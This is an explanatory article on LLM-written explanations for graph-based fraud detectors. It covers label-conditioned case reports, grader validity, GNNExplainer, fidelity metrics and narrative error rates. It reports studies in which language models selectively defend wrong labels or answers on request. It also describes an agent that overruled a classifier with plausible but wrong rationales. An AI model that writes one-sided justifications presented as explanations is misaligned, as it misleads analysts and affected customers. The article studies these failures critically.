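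Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, writes the final reports. It learns from a larger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, by distillation. For each of 1,000 training cases per dataset, DeepSeek attempts a report up to ten times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 grades the attempts. The program keeps the first one that scores at least 4 out of 5 and has the right structure. Qwen then trains on DeepSeek's tool calls as well as its text, so it learns which records to open when it already has the label.

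The system uses no graph model at any stage. The labels come with the datasets, and the system would write the same report about account A for the old fraud model and for its replacement.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) uses similar training on images, in which teacher models explain labels they have already received. It compared these explanations with ones the teachers wrote independently, in cases where the teachers had predicted correctly, and found them similar. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out after-the-fact justification. The comparison leaves out the informative cases, where a teacher would have predicted a different label.

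### What the scores measure

GPT-5.5 also grades the finished reports, with marks from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The overall score is

q = 0.35 × faithfulness + 0.25 × graph grounding + 0.25 × helpfulness + 0.10 × consistency + 0.05 × conciseness

ByteDance set the weights according to its experts' preferences. Faithfulness here means that the records support the report's factual claims. Graph grounding means that the report describes neighbours and links correctly, and consistency means that it agrees with the label. GPT-5.5 is given the complete record and all accessible neighbours for grading, but no graph model's output. The faithfulness mark therefore can't measure whether the text states what a graph model used.

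The researchers tested 400 cases from each of three datasets. YelpReviews and AmazonVideo contain customer reviews, which are linked if, for example, the same user wrote them. AdGov comes from an advertising platform's risk system. Its nodes are daily snapshots of companies, linked by shared identity details such as business registrations.

| Dataset | *FRACTION* | Best other system | GraphNarrator |
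|---|---|---|---|
| YelpReviews | 3.71 | 2.69 | 2.19 |
| AmazonVideo | 4.17 | 2.56 | 2.08 |
| AdGov | 4.10 | 3.03 | 2.13 |

These differences are large. GraphNarrator, which is trained on an explainer's word scores, also scored lower on support in the records, with 1.87 against 3.25 on YelpReviews. So a difference in purpose doesn't fully explain its low scores. But the comparison can't show which system describes a graph model better. The researchers suggest that GraphNarrator's word scores poorly capture which neighbours are relevant in meaning. If a GNN's decision depends on something whose meaning is irrelevant, such as the word "abstract" in a paper's record, a faithful explanation has to include it, and a grader looking for helpful evidence may mark the explanation down.

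GPT-5.5 selected the training examples for Qwen and then graded the results, which could favour Qwen. The effect seems modest, since training on all of DeepSeek's reports instead of only the selected ones lowered the scores only a little.

To check the grader, GPT-5.5, the researchers compared its scores with human judgments of 20 reports from each of the two review datasets. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two graders put the reports in the same order, was 0.72 on YelpReviews and 0.46 on AmazonVideo. With so few reports, a rough 95% interval for the AmazonVideo figure runs from about 0.02 to 0.75. The human graders agreed with GPT-5.5 on whether a report passed (scored at least 3) in 95% and 100% of cases. If the sample came from the finished system, this is weaker evidence for the grader, because GPT-5.5 passed 92% and 99% of that system's reports on these datasets, so humans who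 passed every report would also have agreed with it most of the time. The researchers did not compare the grader with humans on AdGov, the only dataset from a working risk system.

### A label with a known cause

The gap between justification and explanation is easy to see in AmazonVideo, because a simple rule produces its labels. A review counts as risky if it has at least one helpfulness vote and fewer than half of its votes are positive. A review that one of three voters found helpful has a ratio of 0.33 and is risky, but if two had found it helpful, the ratio would be 0.67 and the review would be safe.

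The review got its label only because two out of three voters found it unhelpful. But a case report also has to cover the review's content and its neighbours, so it might mention that the same user posted five similar complaints that week. If the records confirm this, the sentence deserves full marks for faithfulness and graph grounding, even though the user's other reviews play no part in the labelling rule. The system got its highest faithfulness score, 4.22, on this dataset.

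A review's content affects how people vote, so a remark about abusive language could correctly identify why shoppers disliked the review. But that would be a guess about the shoppers, and the experiment can't check it. An unhelpful review also isn't necessarily fraudulent, so a report that treats "risky" as a sign of fraud relies on an unreliable label.

### When the label is wrong

The language model could be given account A twice, with opposite labels. With the label "fraud", it could write, "B and C, which exchange money with A, forward 90% and 80% of what they receive within a day, and A itself forwards half." With the label "safe", it could write, "A keeps half of its incoming money for more than a day, and D, another account it deals with, forwards only 10%." Both explanations use correct numbers and would do well on the rubric, but at least one of them supports a wrong label.

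Running the system twice on each case, once with each label, would show how often this happens. *FRACTION* doesn't report such a test, but its consistency marks offer a hint. They average 4.96 out of 5 on AmazonVideo, so at most four of the 400 reports could have received the lowest mark of 1, and reports that flatly contradicted their label were very rare. This could be because the labels were nearly always well supported, but that would be surprising on a dataset where two or three votes can decide the label.

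The rubric leaves room for a report to disagree with the label, since a report with a consistency mark of 1 and full marks elsewhere would score 4.6, enough to pass the training filter. The pressure to agree probably comes more from the task, which presents the label as something to explain. Watson's prompt for Bitcoin wallets has a similar tension, because it allows a verdict of normal behaviour but first includes the instruction "Explain the suspicious behavior".

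In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) tested how easily language models defend wrong answers, using commonsense questions rather than fraud cases. They told several models to convince readers of a wrong answer. A language model that classified the explanations found selective evidence in 79 out of 100 of GPT-4's. After people read GPT-4's explanations, their average rating of how convincing the wrong answer was rose from 2.96 to 3.53 out of 5. With two other models, the rise was 0.1 or less.

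Newer models do this too. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to argue for wrong options in multiple-choice questions and gave them a way to refuse. On 89% of the questions, GPT-5.1 both chose the correct answer when asked normally and wrote an argument for at least one wrong option. So knowing the right answer doesn't stop a model from defending another one on request. These instructions were blunter than a request to explain a risk label, and the results don't give an error rate for fraud reports, but they make it hard to assume that a language model will object to a bad label.

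The wording of an explanation may hint that the label is wrong. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared explanations with the words that simpler, transparent classifiers relied on. Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned more of the words that pointed to a different answer. A reviewer could treat such words as a warning sign, but this would work badly on a report that omits the contrary evidence.

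The problem would come up regularly even with a good detector. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system for finding money mules at the Singapore bank OCBC. Analysts confirm 89% of its alerts, up from 61% with the rules it replaced. At 302 alerts a month, about 33 go unconfirmed. A system that justifies labels would write a case against each of those customers.

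OCBC's detector is a set of boosted trees that uses a table of customer data, including some features about connections to other customers. A language model receives the ten largest Shapley values, with their signs, and must base its text on them alone. For a false alarm, an accurate narrative of this kind would show the analyst which features led to the detector's error, whereas a case report could only show her what else looks suspicious about the customer.

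### What an investigator needs

There is a good argument for writing case reports even if they don't explain the detector's decision. An investigator has to decide whether someone committed fraud, and the detector's computation is only indirectly relevant to that. She can check a claim about five similar reviews, and if it is true, it is evidence whether or not the detector used it. A perfectly faithful explanation may be useless to her if it only names an embedding column. Some labels also come from people, so there is no model computation to explain.

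This argument works better for some readers than for others. A developer may want to know why a detector keeps flagging innocent customers, and a compliance officer may suspect that it relies on where people live. Both need to know what the detector computed, which they can't learn from a case report.

Even for the investigator, the argument holds only if the evidence was selected fairly. She reads a few records out of hundreds, chosen by a language model that had already been given the label. If the model searched mainly for records that support the label, its report is closer to a one-sided case for that label than a summary of the file. Checking every sentence against the records wouldn't reveal this, because any contrary evidence would be in records the report doesn't mention.

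Little is known about whether such reports help investigators in practice. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation and found human or user-facing evidence in only three. The helpfulness marks in *FRACTION* come from GPT-5.5.

### An agent that can disagree

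One possible remedy is to let the language model reach its own verdict. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tried this on PaySim, a public dataset of simulated mobile payments. The classifier was again a set of boosted trees, not a GNN. Sharma gave 60 transactions with middling fraud scores, half of them fraudulent, to an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B.

The agent could look up four kinds of evidence:

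- the details of the transaction
- the classifier's score and its five largest Shapley values
- facts about the links of the two accounts
- the distance to the most similar known fraudulent and legitimate transactions.

The agent then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give its reasons. It got 39 of the 60 cases right, while calling every score of 0.5 or more "fraud" would have got 43 right. The agent overruled the classifier eight times and was wrong in six of those cases, each time with a coherent rationale. It never answered "escalate".

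One of the six was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 in the simulation's currency. The receiving account had an opening balance of zero and had received money from nine senders. The classifier gave the transaction a fraud probability of 0.677. The agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and wrote that the nine senders could be suspicious. It then decided the transaction was not fraud because the nearest legitimate example, at a distance of 0.014, was closer than the nearest fraudulent one, at 0.072.

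These rationales explain the case rather than the model's decision. The agent did have evidence about the model, since the two largest Shapley values showed that the receiving account's opening balance and an anomaly score had raised the probability, but it used this as one clue among several. The nine senders can't explain the score, because the version of the classifier used for these 60 cases had no graph features. Anyone who took the rationale as an explanation of the classifier would be wrong even about what the classifier decided.

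Sharma concludes that an agent like this is better suited to gathering and documenting evidence than to deciding. The transcripts partly support that view. In all eight disagreements, the agent cited the smaller distance to a legitimate example, so a reviewer could see what it treated as decisive and notice the pattern. Sharma didn't test the transcripts with fraud analysts. The experiment was also small, with one run of a 2024 language model, and a newer model might weigh the distances more sensibly. Still, letting the agent reject a label made its decisions worse here, so that freedom isn't a remedy by itself.

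### Keeping the two answers apart

An explanation can also present a fact about the model as evidence about the customer. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a money-laundering detector that drafts text for suspicious-activity reports from counterfactuals. Some counterfactuals identify particular payments that would have to change, while others identify only an aggregate indicator and no payments. The system used one template for both, so for the second kind it wrote "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". The corrected version states that the finding concerns an indicator and doesn't by itself identify conduct to report.

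Other designs try to make the evidence less one-sided. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) requires the language model to list supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence. The order of the steps may also matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), five small language models compared summaries that carried false labels and were then shown the true ones. The models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, but in only 5% to 22% when they first had to write down quoted evidence that they couldn't edit later. A fraud system could go further and collect the evidence before the language model sees the label.

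Review seems to work better when it is separate from the reasoning that produced the decision. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested agents on 1,247 computer-security alerts. An agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 errors and introduced 79. In a design with a separate challenger and a separate judge, the judge corrected 31 wrong decisions and reversed no correct ones. The alerts aren't graph data, but the same design could be used to check a fraud label, with the challenger looking for records that point to innocence.

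None of these steps shows why a graph model produced its score, so a case file needs a separate entry for that. For account A, the entry on the model would list how much each account contributed to the score. The entry on the case would describe how quickly all four accounts forward money, including the figures that count in A's favour. If the bank switched to the replacement model, it would have to rewrite the entry on the model but could leave the entry on the case unchanged.

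## How reliable is the evidence the language model is given?

Errors in a graph explainer's output carry over into any narrative built on it. Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real GNN's decision, so researchers test explainers indirectly. Some remove the explanation from the graph and rerun the GNN, some rerun the explainer to see whether its answer changes, and others use artificial data in which the correct explanation is known. GNNExplainer, which supplied the evidence for the basketball narratives, has mixed results on these tests, and its worst results are for link scores.

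### How GNNExplainer finds its scores

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, state the search for the most informative small part of the graph as a formula:

maximise MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S), with S no larger than a set limit

Here S is a candidate explanation, consisting of some of the links and features, and Y is the GNN's output. MI is mutual information and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so H(Y | S) measures how uncertain the GNN's output is when it receives only S. Since H(Y) doesn't depend on S, the task is to minimize H(Y | S).

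Trying every S would take too long, because a node with 20 links already has over a million possible sets of links. GNNExplainer gets around this by letting links be partly present. Each link gets a number M, which the logistic function σ squeezes to between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the link by the result. The version that Ying and colleagues actually run minimises

loss = − log P( y | A ⊙ σ(M), X ) + penalties

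where y is the class the GNN predicted, A is the table of links, X holds the features, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. One penalty grows with the size of the mask, and another discourages values between 0 and 1. The program runs the GNN on the weakened graph, adjusts every M slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. At the end it drops the links with low values.

Features have a separate mask. To switch a feature off, the program replaces its value with one drawn at random from the data. Replacing it with zero would miss important features whose values are already close to zero.

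None of these scores can be negative. Link scores lie between 0 and 1, and the feature mask in the paper contains only zeros and ones, though software often returns fractions such as player 57's 0.615. The scores therefore don't show whether a link or feature raised or lowered the prediction. If a narrative based on them gives a direction, the language model added it.

A high score suggests that a link supports the prediction, since the search favours whatever makes class y more probable. Low scores are more ambiguous. Cutting account A's link to D raises the fraud probability from 0.83 to 0.96, so the search should push that link's score towards zero. The size penalty would do the same to a link that had no effect. A language model that receives only these scores can't tell that the link to D lowered the fraud probability.

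The search may also miss the best mask. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut assumes convexity, a mathematical property neural networks lack, but report that it often reaches a good solution.

### Cutting the graph to test an explanation

Fidelity scores test an explanatory subgraph by changing the graph and rerunning the GNN. The two standard forms, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) give them in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, are averages over many cases of

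Fid+ = P(y | G) − P(y | G without S)

Fid− = P(y | G) − P(y | S alone)

G is the full graph and S the explanatory subgraph. If S really drove the prediction, removing it should lower the probability a lot, so a high Fid+ is good. Keeping only S should change little, so Fid− should be near zero or below. Here are both scores for two explanations of account A under the old fraud model, in which the full graph gives 0.83:

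| Explanation | Without it | Fid+ | It alone | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| links to B and C | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.96 | −0.12 |
| link to D | 0.96 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Both scores pick the right explanation here. They are less dependable when removing part of the graph produces something unlike the GNN's training data. If the explanation consisted of all three links, removing them would leave an account that has never exchanged money with anyone. The model would then have to average over zero accounts. If the software fills in zero for that average, the fraud probability is 0.12. That number reflects a programming convention, because the model never learned anything about such accounts.

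Zheng and colleagues give an example from MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. A nitro group, NO₂, is a known cause, and as an explanatory subgraph it has just two bonds. There is no reason to expect a GNN trained on whole molecules to score a two-bond fragment sensibly. Its output for the fragment is still a fact about the GNN, just as it is a fact that A would score 0.67 without B. But neither number should be treated as a measure of what the GNN relied on in the original graph.

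To reduce the problem, they remove a random 10% of the explanation's links rather than all of them, and when they keep the explanation, they also keep a random 90% of everything else. They average over 50 such samples. They tested this on datasets with a known correct explanation, which they damaged by dropping right links and adding wrong ones, and checked whether the scores got worse as the damage grew. For Fid+, the ideal rank correlation with the damage is −1. The original Fid+ gave a correlation with the wrong sign in four of eight combinations of GNN and dataset. The revised version reached −0.99 or better in seven, but in the eighth it ranked the explanations in exactly the reverse order, as the original did.

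Neither version corrects for the size of the explanation. Larger explanations tend to score better, and one that consists of the entire graph gets a perfect Fid−. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reports that when the size limit doubled from 6 to 12, fidelity on MUTAG rose from 0.218 to 0.322 for GNNExplainer and from 0.234 to 0.331 for PGExplainer. The limit made far more difference than the choice of explainer, so a fidelity score means little unless the size of the explanation is also reported.

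### When a second run gives a different answer

A bank that explains the same decision twice should give the same reasons both times. GNNExplainer doesn't guarantee this, because its search involves chance. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) shows it selecting different links on different runs when explaining a GNN's sentiment classification of the same sentence.

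In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) looked for this on a problem with a well-understood answer. They trained GNNs to tell apart two kinds of artificial 300-node network, one with random links and the other with a few heavily connected hubs. The two kinds differ mainly in how degree, the number of links per node, is distributed. Each node came with four features: its degree, its neighbours' average degree, how interconnected its neighbours are, and its core number, which measures how deep in the network it sits.

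Every GNN classified the networks with 100% accuracy, but GNNExplainer often didn't rank degree first. Its rankings also changed with the number of layers, the size of the embeddings and the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that users should treat GNNExplainer's feature scores with caution.

That is sensible advice, but the experiment can't show how much of the variation comes from GNNExplainer, because each new seed also meant training a new GNN. Two GNNs can both be perfect and use different features, especially when three of the four features are closely related, and a faithful explainer should then give different answers. *GRAFT* (2026), which picks out the features that matter to a GNN across a whole dataset, has the same ambiguity. It measures the overlap between the features selected under different seeds,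 as the number shared divided by the number selected in either run. The overlap ranged from 0.11 to 1.00 across pairings of GNN and dataset. If two runs each select ten features, an overlap of 0.11 means they share two.

Separating the two causes requires changing one seed at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this for Shapley values on tabular data. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, and rerunning the explainer caused more on two larger ones. The same method works for graphs, though these figures don't carry over. A bank can accept that its reasons change when it retrains the fraud model, but it would have trouble defending reasons that change when the model and the customer's records stay the same.

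For graphs, the best evidence on that second case is fairly reassuring. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) repeatedly explained the same prediction of the same GNN in *Measuring What Matters*, a benchmark partly from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. GNNExplainer averaged between 0.96 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical scores. But small shifts in the scores can still change the order of the factors, which the narratives depend on. Player 57's top two features, for example, were only 0.016 apart.

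### Comparing explainers on the same model

Explainers that are each consistent can still contradict one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six general-purpose methods on four non-graph datasets and found that they often disagreed. Of the data scientists interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

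Nerini and colleagues offer one way to choose an explainer. They delete links in the order the explainer ranks them and track how quickly the GNN's output falls, then repeat this in random order. Their score, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output more than the random order. Random guessing should score 0.5. For features, they substitute values from other cases instead of deleting them. They tested eight explainers on ten tasks and produced about two million explanations.

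Input×Gradient, which is much older and simpler than GNNExplainer, was the most successful method relative to the computation it required. It calculates how fast the output would change if an input changed slightly, then multiplies that rate by the input's value. For account A, raising B's ratio changes s at a rate of 6/3 = 2, and 2 × 0.9 gives 1.8, exactly B's contribution. The result can be negative, unlike a mask value.

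| Task | GNNExplainer, links | Input×Gradient, links | GNNExplainer, features | Input×Gradient, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classifying nodes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| predicting a number for nodes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| classifying links | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| predicting a number for links | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

GNNExplainer's ranking of links was close to random on three of the four kinds of task. Its ranking of features was good for classifying nodes, which is the task in the basketball example. If these results hold for that example, the sentences about player 57's position and games had decent evidence behind them, but the half of the narrative that covers his Twitter connections had very little.

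This reverses the original result of Ying and colleagues, who found that GNNExplainer beat a gradient method. They argued that gradients suit graphs badly because a link is either there or not and can't change slightly. But they tested a plain gradient, without multiplying it by the input, and compared the explanations with a pattern planted in the data, whereas Nerini and colleagues compared them with the GNN's behaviour.

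The new benchmark has its own weaknesses. It counts ties as losses, which can push a harmless ranking's score below 0.5. It also deletes links one after another, producing the same unnatural graphs that undermine fidelity scores. The benchmark omits PGExplainer and several other well-known methods because they lacked an open-source licence or couldn't handle every task. None of the five datasets comes from finance, and the company hasn't released its code. Still, the gap between 0.54 and 0.86 is too large for ties alone to explain, and Nerini and colleagues note that earlier graph benchmarks also favoured gradient methods.

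### Planting the answer

The other way to check an explainer is to build data in which the correct explanation is known. Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random network of 300 nodes and trained a GNN to recognise each node's place in a house. The correct explanation for a node in a house is that house. Across four such datasets, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives.

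Recent results are weaker, even for gradient methods. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) chose the explainer that best matched the known answers for each GNN. For GIN, a common type of GNN, this was Integrated Gradients, a more elaborate method related to Input×Gradient. Its agreement with the known answers was 0.78 on MUTAG, 0.51 on a simple artificial dataset and only 0.21 on one that combines several shapes.

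An explainer may score low on this test because it misidentified what the GNN used, or because the GNN solved the task another way, in which case the explainer is right to leave out the planted shape. Nerini and colleagues avoid planted answers for this reason. A high score is ambiguous too, because an explainer that highlights the expected nitro group on MUTAG gets a perfect score even if the GNN used something else.

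Tests with known answers do reveal some specific weaknesses, though. A molecule can cause mutations because of an NO₂ group or an NH₂ group, and *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues mathematically that PGExplainer and similar methods can't recover the patterns accurately when a class has more than one. Fraud surely has more than one pattern too. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) includes real molecules in which nothing should stand out, for instance because the relevant group is absent. These cases matter because a language model asked to explain a highlighted subgraph will usually produce an explanation, even when nothing should have been highlighted.

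### Graph models that supply their own explanations

Some GNNs produce an explanation as part of the prediction. An extractor selects a subgraph from the whole graph to serve as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show that the explanation can be completely unrelated to how the model reaches its answer, even though the classifier receives nothing else. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, had already found limits in such models and in the measures used to judge them.

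In their main example, a GNN has to decide whether a graph contains more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. The extractor can compare the colours itself, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means yes and green means no. The predictions are then all correct, even though every explanation is a single irrelevant node.

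In a bank, the irrelevant nodes might be two internal accounts that deal with every customer, one for fees and one for interest. An extractor could select the fee account for every suspected mule. The sentence "The model flagged A because of its payments to the fee account" would then match the GNN's official explanation, and neither would mention B or C.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the best possible accuracy while giving explanations unrelated to how they make their predictions, so high accuracy doesn't rule this out. Someone could train a model to do it on purpose, but it also happened in ordinary training. To detect it, they keep the part of the graph given as the explanation, add back different parts of the rest, and reject the explanation if the prediction changes. On images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, SMGNN was 86.8% accurate, but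 its explanations highlighted the background, and the test rejected 99.5% of them. GSAT was 94.7% accurate on the same images. Its explanations highlighted the digits, and the test rejected 2.4% of them. On MUTAG, the test rejected 64.5% of GSAT's explanations and 75.2% of SMGNN's.

These figures don't estimate how common the problem is in deployed systems. The researchers tuned the models to give short explanations, which makes a one-node code more likely, and the test can reject a faithful explanation when the altered graph is too unusual. They accept these false alarms to miss fewer bad explanations. Fidelity scores miss many bad explanations. On the red and blue graphs, the new test rejected 59.3% of GSAT's explanations, while Fid− rejected 12.0% and its gentler version rejected 6.2%. The gentler version only deletes links, but the answer on these graphs depends on the nodes.

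Another check is to run the model again on its own explanation. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, find that the second explanation often differs from the first, mostly in links that don't matter. They use these differences to correct the scores. If a link's score changes by Δ between the two runs, they multiply the first score by 1 − ηΔ, where η sets the strength of the correction. This adds about 4–6% to the computing time and improved the explanations in their experiments. But rerunning the model would catch only some of the failures that Azzolin and colleagues describe. If the explanation is a lone violet node, it contains no red or blue nodes, so the extractor registers a tie and selects green, which exposes the problem. A lone green node also produces a tie, but the extractor selects green again, so the check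 misses the problem.

### Choosing better evidence

For most graph tasks, Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient, which took at most 0.03 seconds per explanation in their tests, compared with roughly one to three seconds for GNNExplainer. They advise users to run GNNExplainer several times and to recheck any explainer on their own data, using 50 to 100 cases at first and at least 200 before relying on it. But the best method depends on the task. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that gradient methods were ahead on both fidelity and agreement with the expected pattern in one type of task, but not in another.

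Gradient methods also need a model with useful gradients. Many financial systems feed a GNN's embeddings into boosted trees, whose output changes in steps. A slight change to an input usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For these systems, it makes more sense to delete a neighbour and rerun the whole pipeline, as the deposit-fraud system described earlier does. The result is true of the full system, as long as the narrative presents it as what would happen without that neighbour.

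The prompt can also include the explainer's uncertainty. Suppose a bank runs an explainer ten times on account A. Some runs rank B first and others rank C first, but D always comes last. A language model given only one run would name either B or C as the main reason, but with all ten it could write that B and C mattered most, without ranking one above the other.

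## What does the language model get wrong, and how often?

A language model can receive accurate evidence about a graph model and still misreport it. Researchers have measured how often this happens with models of tabular data, where each case is a row of features without links. Language models got the direction of a factor's effect wrong for under 2% to almost 30% of factors, depending mostly on which language model was used. For graphs, researchers have measured only part of the task, mainly how well language models read a graph written out as text.

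### Seven kinds of error

A narrative about account A could be wrong in any of these ways. The evidence is the list of contributions under the old fraud model.

| Error | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| reversed direction | "A's habit of forwarding half its money counted in its favour." | A's ratio added 1.0 to the score. |
| wrong value | "B forwards 60% of what it receives." | B forwards 90%. |
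| wrong ranking | "A's own behaviour mattered most." | A contributed 1.0, B 1.8 and C 1.6. |
| invented factor | "The account is new." | The account's age has a weight of zero. |
| omitted main factor | "The model flagged A because of C." | B contributed the most. |
| added causal story | "B and C use A to hide where their money comes from." | The model has no data on motives. |
| misread link | "B sends money to C." | B and C are each linked only to A. |

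One sentence can contain several of these errors, and some matter more than others. Swapping B and C in the ranking would do little harm, because their contributions are almost equal. Reversing the direction of A's own ratio would be worse, because it might lead a customer to forward her money faster, which would raise her score.

Most of these errors can be found by comparing the narrative with the evidence. Causal stories are harder to count because the evidence contains nothing to compare them with. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) tried to score them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. This worked on isolated statements, where perplexity rose for all but five of the 47 reasons they rewrote to be less sensible.

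Four language models then received evidence with every direction reversed, which should have produced very surprising reasons. Two models gave reasons that were less surprising than their reasons for the true evidence, and the other two models' reasons were not reliably more surprising. So a causal story can sound sensible even when it explains something false.

### A loan decision explained backwards

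*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) examines one loan narrative in detail. The credit model, trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, combines boosted trees with neural networks. Two explainers, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. SHAP estimates Shapley values, while LIME makes small random changes to the case and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. The system averages their results, and phi-2, a small Microsoft language model from 2023, turns the averages into text.

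The applicant is 34, rents a home, earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model puts the probability of default at 94%. The prompt gives phi-2 this probability, the applicant's details and the four largest drivers of the prediction, each with a number and the word "increases" or "decreases".

| Factor | Effect on the predicted risk | In phi-2's narrative |
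|---|---|---|
| loan amount | +0.330 | absent |
| renting | raises it | raises it |
| venture purpose | −0.072 | raises it |
| income | −0.057 | raises it |
| age | −0.009 | raises it |

The narrative attributes the high risk to the applicant's "age, income, and home ownership status". It adds that the venture purpose increases the risk and makes the case unusual. It never mentions the loan amount, which had almost three times the effect of any other factor. The applicant wants to borrow a full year's income, so anyone who looked at the application would probably have started with the loan amount.

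Pratama and Tseng count three reversed directions, but the mistakes differ. Age wasn't one of the four drivers in the prompt, so phi-2 both invented it as a factor and got its direction wrong. Income has only the fifth-largest effect among the factors the audit lists (owning a home has its own entry), so it may not have been in the prompt either. The venture purpose is the clearest reversal, since the prompt apparently listed it as a factor that *decreased* the risk.

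Phi-2 could easily have picked up age and income from other parts of the prompt. The applicant's details include both, and the prompt also names the three inputs to which the credit model is most sensitive in general, with income ranked first. This ranking identifies income as important but doesn't show whether it raised or lowered this applicant's score.

### What caused the reversals?

Pratama and Tseng attribute the failure partly to the evidence. SHAP and LIME share eight of their ten most important features overall, but rank them differently. The rank correlation for those eight is 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few features (p = 0.18). LIME's top feature, owning a home, is eleventh under SHAP. Averaging two rankings that differ this much doesn't produce a consensus, so a narrative that faithfully follows the averaged order may still misrepresent the credit model.

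The direction of some effects also varies from one applicant to another. Across 100 applicants, income pushed the prediction in its more common direction only 53% of the time. This variation may be reasonable, because the same income can be reassuring for a small loan and worrying for a large one. But it makes general statements about income unreliable, and phi-2 receives no information about how stable each direction is.

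These weaknesses explain only some of the errors. The disagreement over order can't explain why the loan amount, the largest driver in the prompt, was missing. Phi-2 also contradicted the direction stated for this applicant, which variation between applicants doesn't explain.

The researchers' other explanation is that phi-2 relied on prior associations about credit, for example that high incomes are good, venture lending is speculative and young borrowers are risky. This fits the venture purpose well but not income, because associating high incomes with good credit should have led phi-2 to the correct direction. A simpler possibility is that the prompt said the risk was high, and phi-2 presented whatever it mentioned as a reason for that. The audit didn't vary the prompt, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

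It also covers only one case, which came with the system's code as a worked example. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the credit model uses no graph. Pratama and Tseng say they have not estimated how often such failures occur. The case does show that a restrictive prompt does not guarantee a faithful narrative. Pratama and Tseng recommend three simple checks on the finished text, which would have caught this failure.

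### Error rates by model

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues developed the method behind most of the available rates. A language model writes a narrative from a table of Shapley values. Another call to a language model extracts what the narrative claims about each factor, and a program compares those claims with the table. This gives three scores:

- sign accuracy, the share of factors with the correct direction
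- rank accuracy, the share in the correct place in the order of importance
- value accuracy, the share of stated feature values that are correct.

Rank accuracy may make the text look worse than it is, because swapping two factors counts as two errors. The scores also measure only how faithful the text is to the explainer's output.

The best models of 2024 already did well. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large each explained 60 predictions about football awards, credit and school results, using four factors per prediction. Sign accuracy was between 96% and almost 100%, and rank accuracy was between 82% and 98%. Narratives written by the research team had a sign accuracy of about 97%, so people make these mistakes too. With much shorter instructions, one model's sign accuracy fell from 96% to 77%, although the prompt still contained all the data.

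*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) repeated the test with newer models on 100 predictions from five datasets. These are the scores for each model's first draft, before any correction.

| Language model | Sign | Rank | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.3% | 89.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 93.0% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 96.8% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
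| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 92.8% | 77.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 69.3% | 99.3% |

Each model also extracted the claims from its own drafts, so a low score can reflect extraction errors as well as errors in the drafts. When all five models extracted claims from the same set of narratives, their average estimates of the set's rank accuracy ranged from 86% to 91%. This difference is too small to explain Llama's 69%, but it could account for some of the gaps near the top of the table.

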